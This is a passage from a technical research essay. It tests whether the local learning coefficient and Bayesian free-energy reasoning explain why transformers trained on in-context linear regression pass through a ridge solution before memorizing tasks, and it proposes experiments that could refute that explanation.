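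The theory also assumes a fixed dataset, while the regression networks see new sequences at every step. It doesn't allow for batch noise being stronger in some directions than in others. The theory derives what the limiting motion along each part of the set should be, but doesn't prove that the noisy process converges to it.

Adam needs its own theory because, according to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), it reduces a different measure of sharpness from stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Gradient noise makes Adam slowly reduce this measure once it is near a set of minima. In the two-weight network that has to output x, all the solutions on the curve ab = 1 have the same LLC, but the trace of the Hessian is 2(a² + b²), which is smallest where a and b are equal. With noisy labels, SGD drifts along the curve toward such a point. The LLC cannot explain this drift because it is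 the same all along the curve.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) comes closest to recovering the posterior itself. It models long runs of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and finds that, under reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions the optimizer can easily reach. A tempered posterior gives the data a different weight from the usual one. This result is encouraging for the late stages of SGD, but the ridge networks train with Adam and turn toward dMMSE while the learning rate is still warming up.

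The warm-up creates a problem for any account based on sampling. In the Langevin theory, the inverse of the learning rate sets how strongly the loss constrains the parameters, much as n does in a posterior. At a constant learning rate, longer training gives the process more time to explore but doesn't strengthen the constraint. During warm-up the learning rate rises and the constraint weakens, so the preference should shift toward simpler solutions, but the networks that pass through ridge move toward more complex ones. Adam's rescaling and the changing size of the gradient noise complicate this comparison, but we still can't simply treat training time as n.

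### Checking the clock at 64 tasks

Suppose we do it anyway and count each training sequence as one sample. The following check isn't in the paper by Carroll and colleagues, but it uses their settings. Their network with 64 tasks turned at step 9,200, after 9.42 million sequences. One unit of averaged squared error is worth 4 units of negative log likelihood (nats) per label, and therefore 64 per sequence of 16 labels. If the posterior is to switch from ridge to dMMSE at that moment, the two leading terms must be equal:

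LLC gap = 64 × loss gap × n / log n = 37.5 million × loss gap

where the loss gap is in squared error.

We can estimate the loss gap by hand from the two prediction formulas. With fewer than eight examples, ridge has an error of roughly one unit for each undetermined dimension. dMMSE improves much faster, because each example leaves only about one in seven of the remaining wrong tasks plausible. The table leaves out the label noise, which is the same for both.

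| Examples seen | Ridge's squared error | dMMSE's squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 to 7, added up | 11.2 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| 8 to 15, added up | 3.0 | Under 0.1 | 3.0 |

The differences add up to 23, so they average about 1.4 over 16 predictions. The dMMSE values for one to three examples are rough, but even if dMMSE gained nothing until the fourth example, the loss gap would still be about 0.9.

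A loss gap of 1.4 requires an LLC gap of about 54 million. The LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters, or 1.3 million for this network, so the required gap is about 40 times the largest possible gap. Counting labels instead of sequences only lowers the required gap to 46 million.

The gap is far larger than the published estimates could show. A network that always predicts zero has a squared error about 7 higher than dMMSE's. At a sampling strength of 30, an estimate above roughly 210 would therefore mean that the sampled networks have a higher average error than the network that always predicts zero.

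Running the calculation the other way gives the crossover for a chosen LLC gap:

| LLC gap | Predicted crossover | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 250 | None, since dMMSE wins at every n | None |
| 1,000 | 40 sequences | 1 |
| 1.3 million, the maximum | 170,000 sequences | About 170 |
| 54 million | 9.4 million sequences | 9,200 |

The formula isn't reliable at 40 samples, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that row. Even the largest possible gap puts the switch near step 170. The lower-order terms also can't offset the loss term, which favors dMMSE by about 870 million nats by step 9,200. To cancel that through a standard normal prior, the squared length of dMMSE's parameter vector would have to be 1.7 billion greater than the other solution's, an average of about 650 per parameter.

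So the formula can't be literally true of training if each sequence counts as one sample. For it to hold, a training sequence would have to count as at most 1/50 of a Bayesian sample, and as less than 1/200,000 with an LLC gap of 1,000.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* has a discount of this kind built in. Its log-odds in favor of the memorizing solution after N training steps are

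γ N^(1−α) × loss gap − complexity gap

The constant α reflects how quickly learning slows down, as in the power laws that describe how a network's loss falls with more data. A predictor's complexity is the compressed size of its code and data, raised to a fitted power. The researchers fitted three constants to 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' outputs in those runs and in held-out conditions. In linear regression, the predictions explained about 97% of the variance on average.

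That is good evidence that a trade-off between loss and complexity can describe these networks if its measure of training time is allowed to grow slowly. It is not evidence for the LLC, because the complexity gap in this formula is fixed and does not grow with log n, and it comes from file compression instead of the loss landscape.

### Why some networks never leave ridge

If effective sample size grows more slowly during training, the crossover comes later but still happens, so the networks trained on 362 or more tasks that stayed at the ridge solution are the clearest mismatch between the theory and training. Carroll and colleagues offer four possible reasons for this and don't choose between them.

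One possible explanation is limited capacity, which would be consistent with the theory because the posterior would have no better region to move to. The network has ample room to store the tasks, but looking up the right one from the context may be harder. Still, if each task needed its own unit in a hidden layer, reducing the width from 512 to 128 should have lowered the threshold to about a quarter of its value, but it fell only slightly.

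Capacity has better support in another setting. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that networks trained on K Markov chains take longer and longer to memorize as K grows. The time between learning the general method and beating it by memorization grows roughly as

1/(7,000 − K)²

so the fit implies that above about 7,000 chains a network would never memorize. In a stripped-down model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns a recognized chain into predictions lowered the limit by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that identifies the chain made almost no difference.

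That result also shows how hard it is to distinguish the second reason, too little training, from limited capacity. According to the fitted curve, memorization takes 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000, and 3,600 times as long with 6,900. A network trained on slightly fewer chains than it can memorize would therefore seem to generalize permanently in any run of practical length.

Some direct evidence supports the explanation that training was too short. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* shows that in one of its simpler tasks, predicting draws from an urn, networks move slowly toward the memorizing solution even at high task diversity. If this result carries over to regression, it contradicts the finding of Raventós and colleagues that more data pushes such networks toward ridge. In the runs of Carroll and colleagues, the loss at 256 tasks was still falling slowly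 when training ended, so that network may have needed more training.

At 362 tasks the case is weaker. The out-of-distribution loss was lowest at step 28,300 of 150,000, with about 94% of the summed learning rate still to come. If a late crossover were the only obstacle, we would expect turning steps to move gradually toward the end of training as M increased. Instead, the network kept the same solution even though most of its training remained.

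The third reason, lost plasticity, would explain that, because the network may be able to switch solutions only early in training, before its normalization weights collapse. Testing this would take little compute: switch a finished ridge network's training data to 32 tasks and measure how quickly it memorizes them. If it memorizes them about as fast as a new network does, lost plasticity can't be the main reason.

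The remaining suggestion is that training differs from Bayesian inference in a way that matters here. By itself this only restates the mismatch, but the Markov-chain experiments make it somewhat more specific. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks skipped the best general method and went straight to memorizing. The researchers attribute this to competition between circuits. Whichever circuit currently predicts better gets more weight in the output and therefore more of the gradient, so an early lead can leave the other circuit with too little gradient to form.

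They tested this by slowing the learning of one part of the general circuit, changing only the gradients and not the network's computation. The boundary moved from about 94 chains to roughly twice that. Because the change does not affect the loss at any parameter setting, it does not affect any LLC either, so no rule based only on loss and LLC can account for the shift.

The free-energy formula predicts the same preference for every seed, but training results varied by seed. At 94 chains, some networks learned the general method early, while others that differed only in their random seed didn't learn it within 50,000 steps.

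This boundary is where the general method first appears as diversity increases, so it corresponds to the onset of transience in regression, not the threshold at 362 tasks. Still, the best evidence for the Bayesian explanation was the crossing of LLC estimates at that onset, and a race between circuits could also produce a boundary there.

A combination of limited capacity and slow memorization looks like the most likely explanation for the upper threshold. It has quantitative support from a similar task, and it fits the slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks. It would also be mostly compatible with the Bayesian account. Lost plasticity or a race between circuits would be harder to reconcile with that account, because then a better solution would exist and training would fail to reach it for reasons that the loss and the LLC don't capture.

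### The weaker claim

One can still defend the weaker claim that loss and LLC influence the order in which a network moves through its solutions, by a rule nobody has found yet. When training takes a network through two solutions, the one with the lower LLC and higher loss should come first. This claim no longer includes the threshold or predicts the turning step, and after the Markov-chain experiments it can't be used to predict which solutions a network will visit.

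The prediction still implies that a network shouldn't approach a solution with both a higher loss and a higher LLC than the one it ends at. The list-sorting transformer is already hard to reconcile with this, because its later solution had both a lower training loss and a lower LLC estimate than the earlier one.

A network that has settled at dMMSE also shouldn't return to ridge with further training on the same tasks. Returning would make its solution simpler but raise the loss, at a stage when accuracy is supposed to matter more than simplicity.

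The claim also limits how the turning step can change with the number of tasks, M. Whatever the unknown rule is, a smaller loss gap or a larger LLC gap should favor ridge for longer. If adding tasks shrank the loss gap and kept the LLC gap steady or increased it, but the turning step came earlier, then loss and LLC would not determine the order even in this loose sense.

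## Results that would count against the explanation

Even in its weaker form, the Bayesian explanation requires the ridge solution to have a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the dMMSE solution that replaces it. Measuring the opposite order would refute the explanation, but only if the measurement were sound. If the spikes in the published LLC curves disappeared when we subtracted a different baseline loss, the explanation would lose some support, but we would have no new evidence against it.

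### Three tests and what the rival accounts allow

In the main rival accounts, ridge comes first because the network learns it faster or because ridge is a partly learned dMMSE. Neither account involves the LLC, so under either one ridge could be simpler or more complex than dMMSE.

The most direct test compares the LLCs of dMMSE and ridge where transience is clear, from M = 16 to M = 128. The ridge networks should come from turning-step checkpoints that have been trained further on new tasks, and the sampling chains should be long enough that running them ten times longer doesn't change the estimates. The explanation predicts a higher LLC for dMMSE at every M in this range. An equal or lower LLC for dMMSE would refute it, because dMMSE also has the lower loss, so the leading terms would favor it from the start. A higher LLC for dMMSE would be only modest evidence for the explanation, since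 a memorized list may well need more precise parameters than a general rule even if something else determines the timing.

The LLC should also rise when a network leaves the ridge solution. In the runs of Carroll and colleagues, the turning step comes later at higher M, so the rise should also come later. If the rise came at the same step in every run, it would have to have another cause, such as the learning-rate schedule. If the rise appears with one baseline or sampler setting and vanishes with another, the measurement has failed. A missing rise counts against the explanation only if the same procedure detects a rise where we know there is one. The toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues could provide this check, because one of its observed transitions raises the exact LLC from 7 to 8.5.

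A third test is to look for transience in a model whose solutions can't differ in LLC. Turnbull and Simon have in effect already run this test.

### Transience with frozen features

Turnbull and Simon trained two-layer random-feature networks, in which the first layer's random weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights that add up its outputs. Such a network can't build one internal circuit for ridge and later replace it with another for dMMSE.

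In the main experiment, the training set had eight tasks of four numbers each, and the network had 8,192 frozen features. Each of three runs used about 3.4 billion sequences. The network began by predicting from the average of the training tasks. After somewhere between 100,000 and a million sequences, its error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's. That error started to rise again after about 10 million sequences, as the network memorized the training tasks.

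A simple polynomial works for every task. With standard normal inputs, the product yᵢxᵢ averages to the hidden task w, so the mean of these products over the context estimates w, whether or not w is on the training list. Multiplying this estimate by the new input gives a prediction of degree three, with one factor from the label, one from its input and one from the new input. Higher-degree terms in dMMSE pull the estimate toward the nearest task on the list. A network that has learned dMMSE only up to degree three therefore predicts roughly as ridge does.

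The match is fairly rough. With 15 examples of a task defined by eight numbers, the degree-three part recovers on average 15/24 of the task, or 63%, while ridge recovers nearly all of it. A degree-five term that ridge and dMMSE share adds another 22%. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to learn features often pick up this term early. Something similar must happen in transformers, because their loss on new tasks comes much closer to ridge's than the degree-three part alone would allow.

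Turnbull and Simon also tailored their features to the problem. They chose features that are linear in the new input and leave out many terms that dMMSE doesn't use, because a general-purpose set would have needed far more data. They expect other features to behave the same way given enough samples, but this is an informed guess.

In another run, with only four tasks of three numbers each, the network generalized almost perfectly and had not memorized the tasks after some 800 million sequences. Turnbull and Simon had chosen tasks with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The run is weaker evidence than it seems that the number of tasks doesn't matter, because each context held 96 examples. With that many examples, by a rough calculation, ridge's squared error is only about 0.0016 above the noise variance of 0.05, so memorizing could have reduced the network's error very little.

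These experiments show that transience doesn't require a difference in LLC. With frozen features, the squared loss is a quadratic function of the trained weights. Its minima form either a single point or a single flat set with the same curvature throughout, so they all have the same LLC. The ridge solution is a point that training passes as the loss falls, not a minimum.

Kernel regression with a small penalty on the weights gives the average prediction of a Bayesian posterior. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, this prediction also comes close to ridge before it approaches dMMSE. The posterior sharpens first in the directions that affect the loss most, without ever switching between two regions. The result therefore counts against an LLC difference as the general cause of transience, but not against comparing training with Bayesian learning. Transformers, unlike kernel regression, learn features,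 so their transience could still arise as Carroll and colleagues propose.

### Removing the fourth cumulant

Turnbull and Simon also tested their theory on transformers by changing the shape of the task set while keeping the number of tasks at 256. Cumulants describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution's. All cumulants beyond the second are zero for a normal distribution, but not for a finite sample from it. The theory explains the effect of task diversity by the shrinking of these higher cumulants as the sample grows.

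In this theory, ridge depends only on the first two cumulants of the tasks. The full third cumulant first appears in dMMSE in terms of degree five, and the full fourth in terms of degree seven. A set of tasks whose third and fourth cumulants are zero should therefore take much longer to memorize.

The transformers had 12 blocks and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. Every task set had a mean of exactly zero and a covariance equal to the identity matrix.

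| Task set | Odd cumulants | Size of the fourth cumulant | Behavior on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random normal draws | Present | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approached ridge, then memorized |
| 128 tasks and their negatives, fourth cumulant reduced | None | 2.39 | Stayed near ridge for longer |
| 128 tasks and their negatives, fourth cumulant removed | None | At most 0.002 | Stayed near ridge to the end of training |

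The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because the random set differs from both in its odd cumulants too. By the end of training, each network had seen about 75,000 sequences per task. That is near the bottom of the range at which the networks of Carroll and colleagues began to move away from the ridge solution, so the last network might have memorized its tasks if it had trained for longer.

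In this experiment, the time of departure varies across the three task sets even though the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE is nearly constant, which the Bayesian explanation does not easily account for. Ridge's error is a linear function of the task and the noise, so its average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks. These are the same for all three sets, so ridge has exactly the same loss on each. The loss of dMMSE should differ only slightly, because a few examples are enough to pick out one task from 256.

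If loss and LLC set the timing, then dMMSE must have a higher LLC for the set with no fourth cumulant than for the set with a reduced one. It isn't obvious why it would, since both sets can be reproduced by storing 128 tasks, or 1,024 numbers, and changing their signs. The random set requires storing 2,048 numbers, yet the network memorized it first.

Nobody has reported LLC estimates for these networks. One of them never reached dMMSE, so the comparison would need networks trained to copy the dMMSE formula for each set. If reliable estimates showed equal LLCs, something besides loss and LLC must help determine when a network leaves ridge. If the LLC were clearly higher for the set with no fourth cumulant, that would support the explanation, since the estimates could easily have come out otherwise.

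### A control whose complexity never changes

The random-feature networks can also be used to check the LLC estimates. Their behavior changes from ridge-like to dMMSE-like, but the LLC of their minima is fixed, so any trend in the estimate during training must be an error. Turnbull and Simon don't propose this control, but it follows from their setup.

Write the network's output as a sum of frozen features φⱼ, each multiplied by a trained weight aⱼ. The loss is

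L(a) = L(a*) + ½ (a − a*)ᵀ H (a − a*)

where a* is a minimum and H, the Hessian, is twice the average of φφᵀ. H doesn't depend on a, so it is the same at every checkpoint. If the 8,192 features are linearly independent, the LLC is 4,096.

The estimate at each checkpoint has two parts. The first comes from the curvature, H, which is constant throughout training. The second is the slope error, which equals −nβ times the amount the loss falls as the chain moves downhill. This error is most negative early in training and shrinks toward zero as the network approaches the minimum, so the estimate rises even though the complexity hasn't changed.

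The size of this false rise depends on the sampler settings. The table uses the settings from Carroll and colleagues and assumes that a ridge-like checkpoint has a loss 0.6 above the minimum, with all of that excess in directions that have the same curvature.

| Curvature of the remaining directions | Share of the loss recovered by the chain | False rise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 17.8 |
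| 0.1 | 38% | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.1 |

A random-feature network learns to memorize late because the loss changes slowly in those directions, so at these settings the false rise might be too small to notice. The control should therefore include chains of several lengths. Subtracting the known minimum loss wouldn't solve the problem in short chains, because the estimate would then include all the loss the chain had not recovered, and it would fall during training instead of rising.

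This makes the control a good way to choose a procedure before looking at the transformers. A researcher would save checkpoints of a random-feature network before, at and after its turning point, then run each combination of baseline, chain length and localization strength on them. The network has only 8,192 trained weights, so a computer can find the minimum and all the curvatures exactly, and the researcher would know what each chain should return. Only procedures that give a flat curve for this network and a rising one for the toy autoencoder should be used on the regression transformers.

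A procedure could pass both checks and still be inaccurate in a transformer, where curvature changes during training. But a procedure that reports growing complexity in a random-feature network can't be used to show that complexity grows in a transformer.

### A trade-off without the LLC

A trade-off between loss and complexity can also describe transience without any measurement of the loss landscape. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of the general and memorizing predictors. The weights depend on the log-odds formula described earlier, which measures complexity by compressed size with a fitted exponent. For linear regression, the predicted weights correlate at 0.99 with the networks' measured position between the two predictors.

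Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorization takes over:

N* = [ complexity gap / (γ × loss gap) ]^(1/(1 − α))

Here γ is a fitted constant, not the localization strength. The exponent is greater than 1 because evidence accumulates more slowly than training time. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would make the wait four times as long. When the loss gap is very small, the wait is so long that a network would keep the general method in any practical run.

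The researchers tested the formula on predicting draws from an urn. The time of the switch grew superlinearly with the number of urns, as predicted, although the last two measured points drifted from the curve. They used a decaying learning rate because it kept the networks closer to the theory, and they think its effect wore off late in training.

The regression runs of Carroll and colleagues neither clearly support nor clearly contradict this prediction. From M = 16 to M = 128, the turn time grows more slowly than the number of tasks when measured in steps, but much faster when measured by the summed learning rate. The turning step also marks when the model starts to depart from ridge, whereas the formula describes the halfway point.

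The formula works without the LLC, which raises the question of what the LLC would add. Its main advantage is that it depends on the particular network, while the size of compressed code is the same whichever network runs it. This matters because wider networks memorized more readily in these experiments. The researchers had to fit a new complexity exponent for each width, and it fell exponentially as width increased. They suggest that a measure of how many parameters a particular network effectively uses could improve their account, and the LLC is a natural candidate.

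A fair test would replace the compressed size with the measured LLC gap, drop the fitted exponent, and predict the turning steps of networks whose widths were not used in the fit. If the LLC explains the effect of width without refitting, it adds something that compression can't. It should also predict the turning steps better than the simplest alternative, a count of the 8M numbers in the task list. If it doesn't, the general idea of a trade-off might still hold, but there would be little reason to measure complexity with the LLC.

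The task sets with different fourth cumulants are a problem for both measures. The loss gap is nearly the same for each set, and the sets with paired tasks shouldn't be larger than the random one when compressed. The compression formula would therefore predict departures at similar times for all three sets, or earlier for the paired ones.

### Learning speed and shared components

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains transience in classification by two almost independent parts of a network. Attention quickly learns to copy a label from the context, while the feed-forward layers slowly memorize labels. Copying later fades because weight decay acts more strongly on the attention parameters. On this account, the LLC estimate could rise sharply when copying appears, rise slowly during memorization and fall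 when copying fades. It needn't rise at the turning step, and the general method could even have the higher LLC. The account can't explain the departure from ridge as it stands, because Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay. In regression, however, the lower loss of dMMSE could drive the change instead.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* supports a similar race between a general method and memorization for Markov chains. The general method took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorization slowed as the number grew. If the same holds in regression, networks should approach ridge at about the same step for every M and differ mainly in when they move away from it. This can be checked from the saved loss curves without LLC estimates.

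*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods can share parts. In its two-layer classification network, the second layer hardly changed once it had formed. The switch happened in the first layer, where attention heads stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as before. The slow growth of the later method also helped the general one appear. An LLC curve for such a network could pass smoothly through the switch, so the absence of a spike would not be surprising. Refined LLC estimates should be nearly flat for the second layer and change mainly in the first.

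The same researchers then made the general method, copying from the context, last by using the identical image in the context and the question instead of two drawings of the same character. This fits the loss half of the trade-off, because copying has no disadvantage in accuracy when the images match exactly. Testing the complexity half would require changing the LLC of one solution without changing the losses.

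### Changing complexity on purpose

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) studies transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correct if they nest properly. The training data leaves out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but don't nest, so a network can get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned. Both rules have almost no training loss, so in the Bayesian account, which one the network learns depends on the LLC.

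Wang and Murfet first estimated how much each solution's LLC would change if a given training string became slightly more common. They did this by measuring how the loss on that string covaries with the overall loss among the sampled networks. They then generated more strings of the types that affected the two solutions most differently, checked the LLCs on the new data, and trained 100 networks on each version of the dataset.

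| Training data | Effect on the estimated LLCs | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that nest except for two closing parentheses at the end | Nesting rule's rose, counting rule's hardly changed | 0.004 |
| Extra strings whose counts are almost equal | Both fell, the nesting rule's by more | 0.497 |

Scores on the omitted strings are near 1 for networks that check nesting and near 0 for networks that count. The first change to the data worked as designed, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second change was meant to raise the counting rule's local learning coefficient (LLC), but it lowered the LLCs of both rules. The nesting rule still became simpler relative to counting, and more networks learned it.

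This is the best evidence so far that LLC measurements can predict what gradient training will do, but it has two weaknesses. New training strings change the gradients as well as the LLCs, so they could make one rule faster to learn for reasons unrelated to its complexity. The unplanned result is also less informative than it might have been, because the intended change would have favored nesting too. If the LLC gap had moved in the opposite direction from the one intended, the result would have shown whether the measured gap predicts which rule the networks learn.

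The design would still suit ridge and dMMSE, but the two solutions differ in loss, and reweighting the data would normally change the loss gap along with the LLCs. Ridge has the same loss on all task sets with zero mean and identity covariance, so with these sets only dMMSE's loss could change the gap.

One such set is the 256 corners of a cube in eight dimensions, the tasks whose eight numbers are each +1 or −1. A short rule describes the whole set, so a network may be able to represent dMMSE with far fewer precise parameters. The set's fourth cumulant has a size of 5.66, and an experimenter could scale the fourth cumulant of a random set of 128 tasks and their negatives to match. The Bayesian explanation then predicts a lower LLC for dMMSE and an earlier departure from ridge on the cube than on the random set. The cumulant theory predicts that the two departures happen at roughly the same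 time, but not exactly, because the higher cumulants would differ.

The experimenter would have to confirm that dMMSE has about the same loss on both sets and a lower LLC on the cube. If the LLCs were equal, the intervention would have failed and the experiment would not have tested the explanation. If the LLC was lower on the cube but the transformer did not leave the transient solution earlier, and this held over many seeds, the result would count against the explanation.

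### The tests side by side

One row of the table tests only the measurement. An estimate is "sound" if the procedure that produced it passes the checks on the random-feature network and the toy autoencoder.

| Test | Result the explanation predicts | Result that would count against it | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound LLC estimates for ridge and dMMSE at M = 16 to 128 | dMMSE has the higher LLC | The LLCs are equal, or ridge's is higher | Partly: Carroll and colleagues found the predicted order for final networks, with short chains |
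| Sound LLC curves through the turning step, with the collapse of normalization weights prevented | A rise that moves with the turning step as M changes | No rise, or a rise at the same step for every M | Partly: spikes appear at some lower values of M, without these checks |
| Transience in a model whose minima all have the same LLC | None, if LLC differences are the general cause | The model generalizes, then memorizes | Yes: Turnbull and Simon found transience, which rules out the LLC as the general cause but not as the cause in transformers |
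| LLC estimates during training of a random-feature network | A flat curve, if the procedure is sound | None: a trend discredits the procedure, not the explanation | No |
| LLCs of dMMSE for task sets with different fourth cumulants | A higher LLC where the network leaves ridge later | Equal LLCs despite different departure times | Partly: the departure times are known, the LLCs are not |
| The LLC gap in place of compressed size in a formula for the turning step | Better predictions across network widths than a count of stored numbers | No improvement, which would make the LLC unnecessary | No |
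| Cube corners compared with random tasks and their negatives | A lower LLC for dMMSE and an earlier departure | A lower LLC without an earlier departure | No |
| Training data changed to shift the LLCs of two solutions with equal loss | More networks learn the solution that became relatively simpler | No shift, or a shift the other way | Yes, for parentheses: Wang and Murfet found the predicted shift twice |
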